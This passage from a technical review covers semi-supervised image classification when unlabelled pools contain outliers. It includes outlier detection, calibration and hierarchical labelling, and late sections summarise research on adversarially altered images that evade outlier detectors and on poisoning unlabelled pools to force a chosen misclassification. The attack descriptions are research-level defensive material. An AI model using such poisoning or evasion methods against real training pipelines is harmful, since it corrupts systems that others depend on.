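No experiment has yet taken one strong pretrained model and a contaminated unlabelled pool, and compared adapting the model on the labels alone, on the labels plus the raw pool, and on the labels plus the filtered pool. Park and colleagues came closest when they tested OpenCoS with a DINO-pretrained transformer, but OpenCoS kept the rejected images in the FixMatch loss, so their comparison does not measure the gain from removing outliers.

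## How far the trained model can be relied on

High accuracy on animal pictures does not show how the trained classifier will respond to a picture of a truck or a chair. Its response depends partly on which outliers the unlabelled pool contained and how the training method handled them.

### Outliers inside and outside the pool

Fan and colleagues distinguish seen outliers, whose classes occur in the unlabelled pool, from unseen outliers, whose classes appear only at test time. If the labelled classes are all animals and the unlabelled pool contains animals and vehicles, a truck is a seen outlier and a chair is an unseen one.

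A detector can easily learn to reject trucks without learning to reject chairs. *OpenMatch* (2021) introduced a design in which the classifier picks a class, and that class's own detector then accepts or rejects the image. If the labelled classes are six animals, the horse detector's labelled examples of what to reject are all pictures of the other five. These examples don't determine its output in parts of the feature space where no animal lies. Some methods, such as SSB, also train the detector on suspected outliers from the unlabelled pool, but if the pool contains trucks and no chairs, the detector may still not learn to reject chairs. SAL, for example, missed many more photographs of places when its pool contained no such photographs.

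Choi, Heo and colleagues (2026) compared seven methods on seen and unseen outliers in *FedBARE*. They used federated learning, in which many devices each train on their own images and a server combines the results. The server held all the labels, and 100 devices held unlabelled mixtures. The table gives the AUROC of five of the methods, on seen and then unseen outliers, with the same mixture on every device. CIFAR-10 had 20 labels per class and CIFAR-100 had 40.

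| AUROC, seen / unseen (%) | CIFAR-10, 6 known classes | CIFAR-100, 80 known classes |
|---|---|---|
| FixMatch, federated | 21.5 / 58.7 | 53.8 / 70.6 |
| FedOpenMatch | 55.1 / 69.2 | 67.2 / 60.4 |
| ProSub, federated | 63.0 / 55.6 | 75.0 / 72.6 |
| SSB, federated | 94.1 / 88.9 | 77.7 / 72.5 |
| FedBARE | 95.0 / 90.6 | 76.6 / 74.4 |

The two strongest detectors, SSB and FedBARE, did two to five points worse on unseen outliers. FedBARE's AUROC was lower on unseen outliers in ten of the 12 settings, and four points lower on average across all 12.

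Plain FixMatch showed the opposite pattern in all 12 settings. An AUROC of 21.5% means it was more confident about the vehicle than the animal in nearly four out of five vehicle–animal pairs. As in Fan and colleagues' tests without separate heads, this was probably because it had trained on the vehicles as if they were animals. Outliers in the pool therefore help detection only if the method treats them as outliers.

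The comparison probably understates how hard it is to detect new classes. The seen outliers are held-out classes of the same CIFAR dataset, while the unseen ones come from other collections and include house numbers and random noise, which a detector may recognise by their source or style. A fairer test would include one held-out class, such as trucks, in the unlabelled pool and then test the detector on another, such as ships, that was not in the pool.

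FedBARE tries to cover the gaps with artificial negatives. It rescales the features so that the spread within a class is about the same in every direction. It then places points around each class in random directions, at a distance of

$$r_k = D_k^{\min} + \sqrt{d}$$

where $D_k^{\min}$ is the distance from class $k$ to the nearest other class and $d$ is the number of features. With 100 features and the nearest class 6 away, the points lie 16 away. They train the horse detector to answer "not a horse" and have no effect on the targets of the other detectors, so it does not matter if one of them happens to land near the deer. Together with matching artificial positives, they raised the overall AUROC by 1.5 to 6.9 points in four settings where the devices held very different mixtures. The standard deviation over three seeds was between two and five points, so the smaller gains could be chance.

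### Failures that accuracy does not reveal

Detection can get worse while accuracy improves. Choi, Heo and colleagues trained the federated FixMatch on CIFAR-100 with and without outliers in the pool. Accuracy followed a similar curve in both runs, but the AUROC of the model's confidence rose throughout training on the clean pool and fell on the contaminated one. In one setting, FedOpenMatch detected outliers no better than chance, with an AUROC of exactly 50% in all three seeds, because its outlier probabilities had saturated and every test image got the same score. Its accuracy on the known classes was still above chance.

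Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *C-Score*, call this kind of problem accuracy masking and propose measurements to log during training. One of them is the class concentration index:

$$\text{CCI} = \sum_{c=1}^{K} \bar p_c \ln(K\,\bar p_c)$$

Here $\bar p_c$ is the average probability that the model gives to class $c$ over a batch of unlabelled images, and $K$ is the number of classes. The index is zero when the predictions are spread evenly. They trained FixMatch with 40 CIFAR-10 labels and 50,000 in-class images, then added 50,000 pictures of house numbers. Accuracy hardly changed, going from 71.34% to 70.51%, but the index rose from 0.14 to 0.55.

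The rise need not mean hidden damage, though Chen, Fu and colleagues interpret it that way. If the model labelled every in-class image correctly and called every house number a bird, its average prediction would be 55% bird and 5% for each of the other nine classes. That would give an index of 0.63 without any error on the known classes. Few house numbers entered the loss, because they passed the confidence threshold only about 3% as often as in-class images.

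The index also changed least where the harm was greatest. Adding CIFAR-100 pictures cut FlexMatch's accuracy from 79.19% to 64.30% but raised its index only from 0.02 to 0.05. The average entropy of the predictions, which measures how uncertain they are, rose clearly, from 0.37 to 0.86. Neither measure needs labels, so it makes sense to log both. A jump in either is a reason to inspect the pool, but it doesn't prove that the classifier has got worse.

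### Calibration

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right about 90% of the time when it is 90% confident. The usual measure of the mismatch is the expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts $n$ predictions into $M$ bins by confidence:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

$\text{acc}(B_m)$ and $\text{conf}(B_m)$ are the accuracy and the average confidence in bin $m$. Suppose half the predictions have a confidence of 0.95 and are right 80% of the time, and the other half have a confidence of 0.65 and are right 60% of the time. The ECE is then 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.10.

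Overconfidence misleads people who use the model and lets wrong pseudo-labels into training. *CaliMatch* (Bae, Kim and Do, 2025), which builds on OpenMatch, therefore calibrates both the classifier and the outlier detector during training. After every epoch, it measures how often the predictions in each confidence bin are correct on labelled validation images. Suppose the model is 97% confident that a labelled image shows a deer, but its predictions at that confidence are right only 82% of the time. The training target for the image becomes 0.82 for "deer" instead of 1, and the remaining 0.18 is shared among the other five classes. *CaliMatch* softens the detector's targets in the same way.

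An unlabelled image then enters the pseudo-label loss only if

$$\sum_k p_k q_k > 0.5 \quad\text{and}\quad \max_k p_k > 0.95$$

where $p_k$ is the classifier's calibrated probability for class $k$ and $q_k$ is the probability from that class's own detector. A truck with $p = 0.97$ for "horse" and $q = 0.3$ from the horse detector has a sum of about 0.3, so it stays out.

The table gives accuracy and ECE on the known classes when 60% of the pool comes from unknown classes. There are 50 labels per class for house numbers, 400 for CIFAR-10 and 100 for the other two.

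| Accuracy (%) / ECE | Labels only | Filter of Yu and colleagues | FixMatch | OpenMatch | CaliMatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 85.82 / 0.203 | 86.77 / 0.058 | 94.20 / 0.036 | 95.67 / 0.026 | 96.56 / 0.006 |
| CIFAR-10 | 76.96 / 0.121 | 79.74 / 0.062 | 85.52 / 0.116 | 86.19 / 0.115 | 87.62 / 0.029 |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.24 / 0.340 | 63.02 / 0.083 | 64.66 / 0.257 | 65.65 / 0.256 | 68.56 / 0.025 |
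| Tiny-ImageNet | 39.68 / 0.513 | 41.04 / 0.133 | 42.90 / 0.408 | 44.02 / 0.413 | 44.66 / 0.233 |

CaliMatch had the best accuracy on all four datasets, beating OpenMatch by 0.6 to 2.9 points. It was also far better calibrated than FixMatch and OpenMatch, which were overconfident by about 25 points on average on CIFAR-100. On Tiny-ImageNet, the filter of Yu and colleagues was less accurate than CaliMatch but better calibrated. Bae and colleagues attribute the better calibration to the image blending in MixMatch, the method that filter builds on.

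The method needs many labels. Bae and colleagues set aside 10% of each training dataset for validation. If that means 10% of the full CIFAR-10 training set, the validation set has 5,000 images, about 3,000 of them animals. The animal images alone would outnumber the 2,400 labelled images the model trains on. With a few dozen labels, most confidence bins would be nearly empty.

On CIFAR-100, CaliMatch's detector was better calibrated than OpenMatch's but no better at finding outliers. Its expected calibration error was 0.114, compared with 0.338 for OpenMatch. Its F1 score, which combines the share of outliers caught with the share of flagged examples that are outliers, was 0.687, compared with 0.696. The test outliers came from classes that were also in the unlabelled pool, so the experiment doesn't show how well either detector finds outliers from unseen classes.

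The classifier's expected calibration error (ECE) is measured only on known classes. Suppose a calibrated classifier trained on animals labels 100 images with 90% confidence, and 20 of them are trucks. It gets 72 of the 80 animals right and all the trucks wrong, so its accuracy is 72%. Yuan and colleagues also say that CaliMatch and similar methods assume balanced classes and perform poorly when the unlabelled pool is imbalanced.

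### A broader category instead of a rejection

Rejecting an image as unknown gives little information about what it shows. A wildlife monitoring system that meets an unfamiliar species of finch could more usefully report "a songbird, species unknown". In *Semi-Supervised Hierarchical Open-Set Classification*, Wallin, Kahl and Hammarstrand (2026) train a model to do this from a mixed pool. They assume that the known classes are the end points of a tree, such as a biological taxonomy, and that each unknown class belongs at one of the branching points above them.

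Ordinary pseudo-labels work badly for this. When the model assigned an image to a branching point, its confidence was unrelated to whether it had picked the right one. But about 59% of these predictions were either correct or too general, most often by one level. Wallin and colleagues therefore use subtree pseudo-labels, which add up the probabilities of a branching point and everything below it. Suppose the model gives an image 45% for one known finch, 35% for another, 17% for an unknown songbird and 3% for everything else. No single label has a high probability, but "some kind of songbird" has 97%, so the model can train on that label.

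The other problem is that the labels for unknown classes become too specific as training continues, until the model assigns the unknown finch to a known species. Wallin and colleagues noticed that the model assigns most of the correct labels for a branching point early in training and the wrong ones in a separate, later wave. Their remedy, age-gating, stops the model from assigning new labels to a branching point once the first wave has died down.

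The method classifies features from DINOv2. On iNaturalist19, a collection of photographs of plants and animals, it used only 20 labels per known class and matched a model trained on all the labels. It also beat the simpler approach of adapting the pretrained features using only the labelled examples.

This approach requires a taxonomy, which many tasks lack, and it can only assign a class that fits nowhere to the root of the tree. The test images come from the same distribution as the unlabelled pool, so the model was trained on unlabelled examples of the unknown classes. A species missing from the pool would be a harder test.

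### Inputs altered to pass the detector

The outliers so far were all accidental. A detector that separates them well may still fail when someone deliberately alters an image. *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (Fort, 2022) showed this for some of the best detectors of the time. Fort used a large vision transformer with CIFAR-100 as the known data and altered 128 CIFAR-10 images, changing each pixel value by at most 1/255 of its range, too little for a person to notice.

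| AUROC (%) | Unaltered pictures | Altered pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 94.28 | 27.48 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 97.98 | 41.33 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 97.11 | 71.84 |
| CLIP with class names | 94.68 | below 10 |

The Mahalanobis distance reached 41.33%, which means it usually rated an altered outlier as more normal than a real CIFAR-100 picture. Small changes to the outlier are enough because an image at this network's resolution has more than 400,000 pixel values, and many tiny changes that all lower the score add up.

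Averaging several detectors improved robustness, as did using smaller images. Relative Mahalanobis distance lost much less performance than the ordinary version, but it discards most directions when there are only a few known classes. Fort assumed that the attacker can compute how the score responds to each pixel, which requires access to the network. A filter built on a downloaded encoder is probably more exposed than one built on a private network, since the attacker can download the same encoder.

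### Poisoned pools

An attacker can also tamper with the unlabelled pool before training. A project that collects images from the internet has little control over who uploaded them. *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning* (Carlini, 2021) studies an attacker who wants the trained model to misclassify one particular image.

The attack inserts a series of images that change gradually from an ordinary example of the wrong class into the target image. The model pseudo-labels the first image correctly, then gives the same label to each neighbouring image in turn until the label reaches the target.

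Across three datasets and three methods (MixMatch, UDA and FixMatch), 67% of attacks succeeded when 0.1% of the unlabelled pool was poisoned, and 91% succeeded when 0.5% was poisoned. For CIFAR-10, 0.1% is about 50 images. Each combination had only eight attempts, so the figures for individual methods are rough. In a separate experiment with 1,600 shortened training runs, the success rate was 51%. The attacker in these tests knew at least one labelled image. Without that knowledge, about half of the attacks succeeded when 1% of the pool was poisoned.

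The poisoned models were as accurate as clean ones on the ordinary test set, so neither test accuracy nor a labels-only baseline would have revealed the attack. More accurate methods were easier to poison. FixMatch was the most vulnerable, and the attack rarely worked on older methods that reached only about 60% accuracy. Extra labels gave MixMatch some protection, reducing successful attacks on CIFAR-10 from five in eight with 40 labels to one in eight with 4,000. They did not help FixMatch, where the attack succeeded in seven of eight attempts at both label counts.

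A distance filter is poor protection against this attack because it accepts whatever lies close to the labelled images. The images at the two ends of the inserted series can be ordinary in-class pictures. A filter might reject simple blends between them because they look odd, but Carlini also made the intermediate images with a generative network to make them look more natural, and the attack still succeeded in nine of ten attempts with 1% of the pool poisoned. If the inserted images score like normal ones, a filter that accepts 95% of in-class images will remove two or three out of 50, which might occasionally stop the attack. Carlini did not test a filter of this kind.

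He also tested two other defences. Grouping images by pixel similarity and deleting the largest group removed the poisoned images, but an attacker could avoid this by shifting or recolouring them slightly. The stronger defence tracks the model's predictions for each image during training. Predictions for an ordinary image depend on many other images, whereas predictions for the poisoned images depend mainly on one another and so change in step. By this measure, the average distance between an image and its nearest neighbours was about 0.02 for ordinary images and below 0.0002 for every poisoned one.

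The defence separated poisoned images from clean ones completely whenever the attack had worked. When the attack had failed, the defence still caught all the poisoned images and wrongly flagged about 0.1% of the clean ones. The clean images it came closest to flagging were near-duplicates, which a project can usually do without. The defence doubles the training time, because the model has to train again on the cleaned pool. Carlini expects that later attacks will defeat it.

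### Checks to run before relying on the model

The most useful check is to label a random sample of the pool by hand and keep it out of training. The sample gives an estimate of the contamination rate and shows what the method does with the outliers. In one run, Choi, Heo and colleagues found that pseudo-labelling would have selected 89% of the vehicles but only 61% of the animals with the correct label. A sample of 200 images would easily have revealed this. Showing that a filter is safe is harder. If the sample contains 60 outliers and the filter accepts none of them, it could still accept as many as 5% of the outliers in the whole pool.

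Comparing a model with a baseline trained only on the labels shows whether the unlabelled pool helped. On the 810 categories of Semi-iNat-2021, starting from random weights, Kong and colleagues measured an accuracy of 12.10% for the labels alone, 12.21% for OpenMatch and 13.86% for FixMatch. With its filter and more than 300,000 unlabelled images, OpenMatch improved on the baseline by 0.11 points.

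The comparison should use the accuracy of the model that will be deployed, not the best accuracy reached during training. Choi, Heo and colleagues trained a federated method called SemiFL on six CIFAR-10 classes, once with a clean pool and once with outliers added. Both runs peaked at about 73%, but the clean one finished at 64.4% and the contaminated one at 16.7%, the accuracy of random guessing. Nine of the 18 runs in their main CIFAR-10 experiments also collapsed. By the end of the contaminated run, every pool image passed the confidence threshold, compared with 7% in the clean run, and this warning sign can be checked without labels. With enough labelled validation images, training can also be stopped before the collapse.

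If the model has to reject unfamiliar inputs, it needs a test on outlier classes that were not in the pool. When the pool has recognisable parts, such as one folder per search term, one unwanted part can be left out of training and the AUROC on it compared with the AUROC on an unwanted part that stayed in. Otherwise new images are needed, preferably from the same source as the labelled ones, so that the detector cannot succeed just by recognising the source. With 50 outliers and 100 known images, an AUROC near 90% has a standard error of two or three points, so a gap the size of FedBARE's would be hard to see. If the encoder is pretrained, overlap with its pretraining data can still make the test too easy. The excluded part may also be an easy one, so it is worth repeating the test with a different part left out, though this requires another training run.
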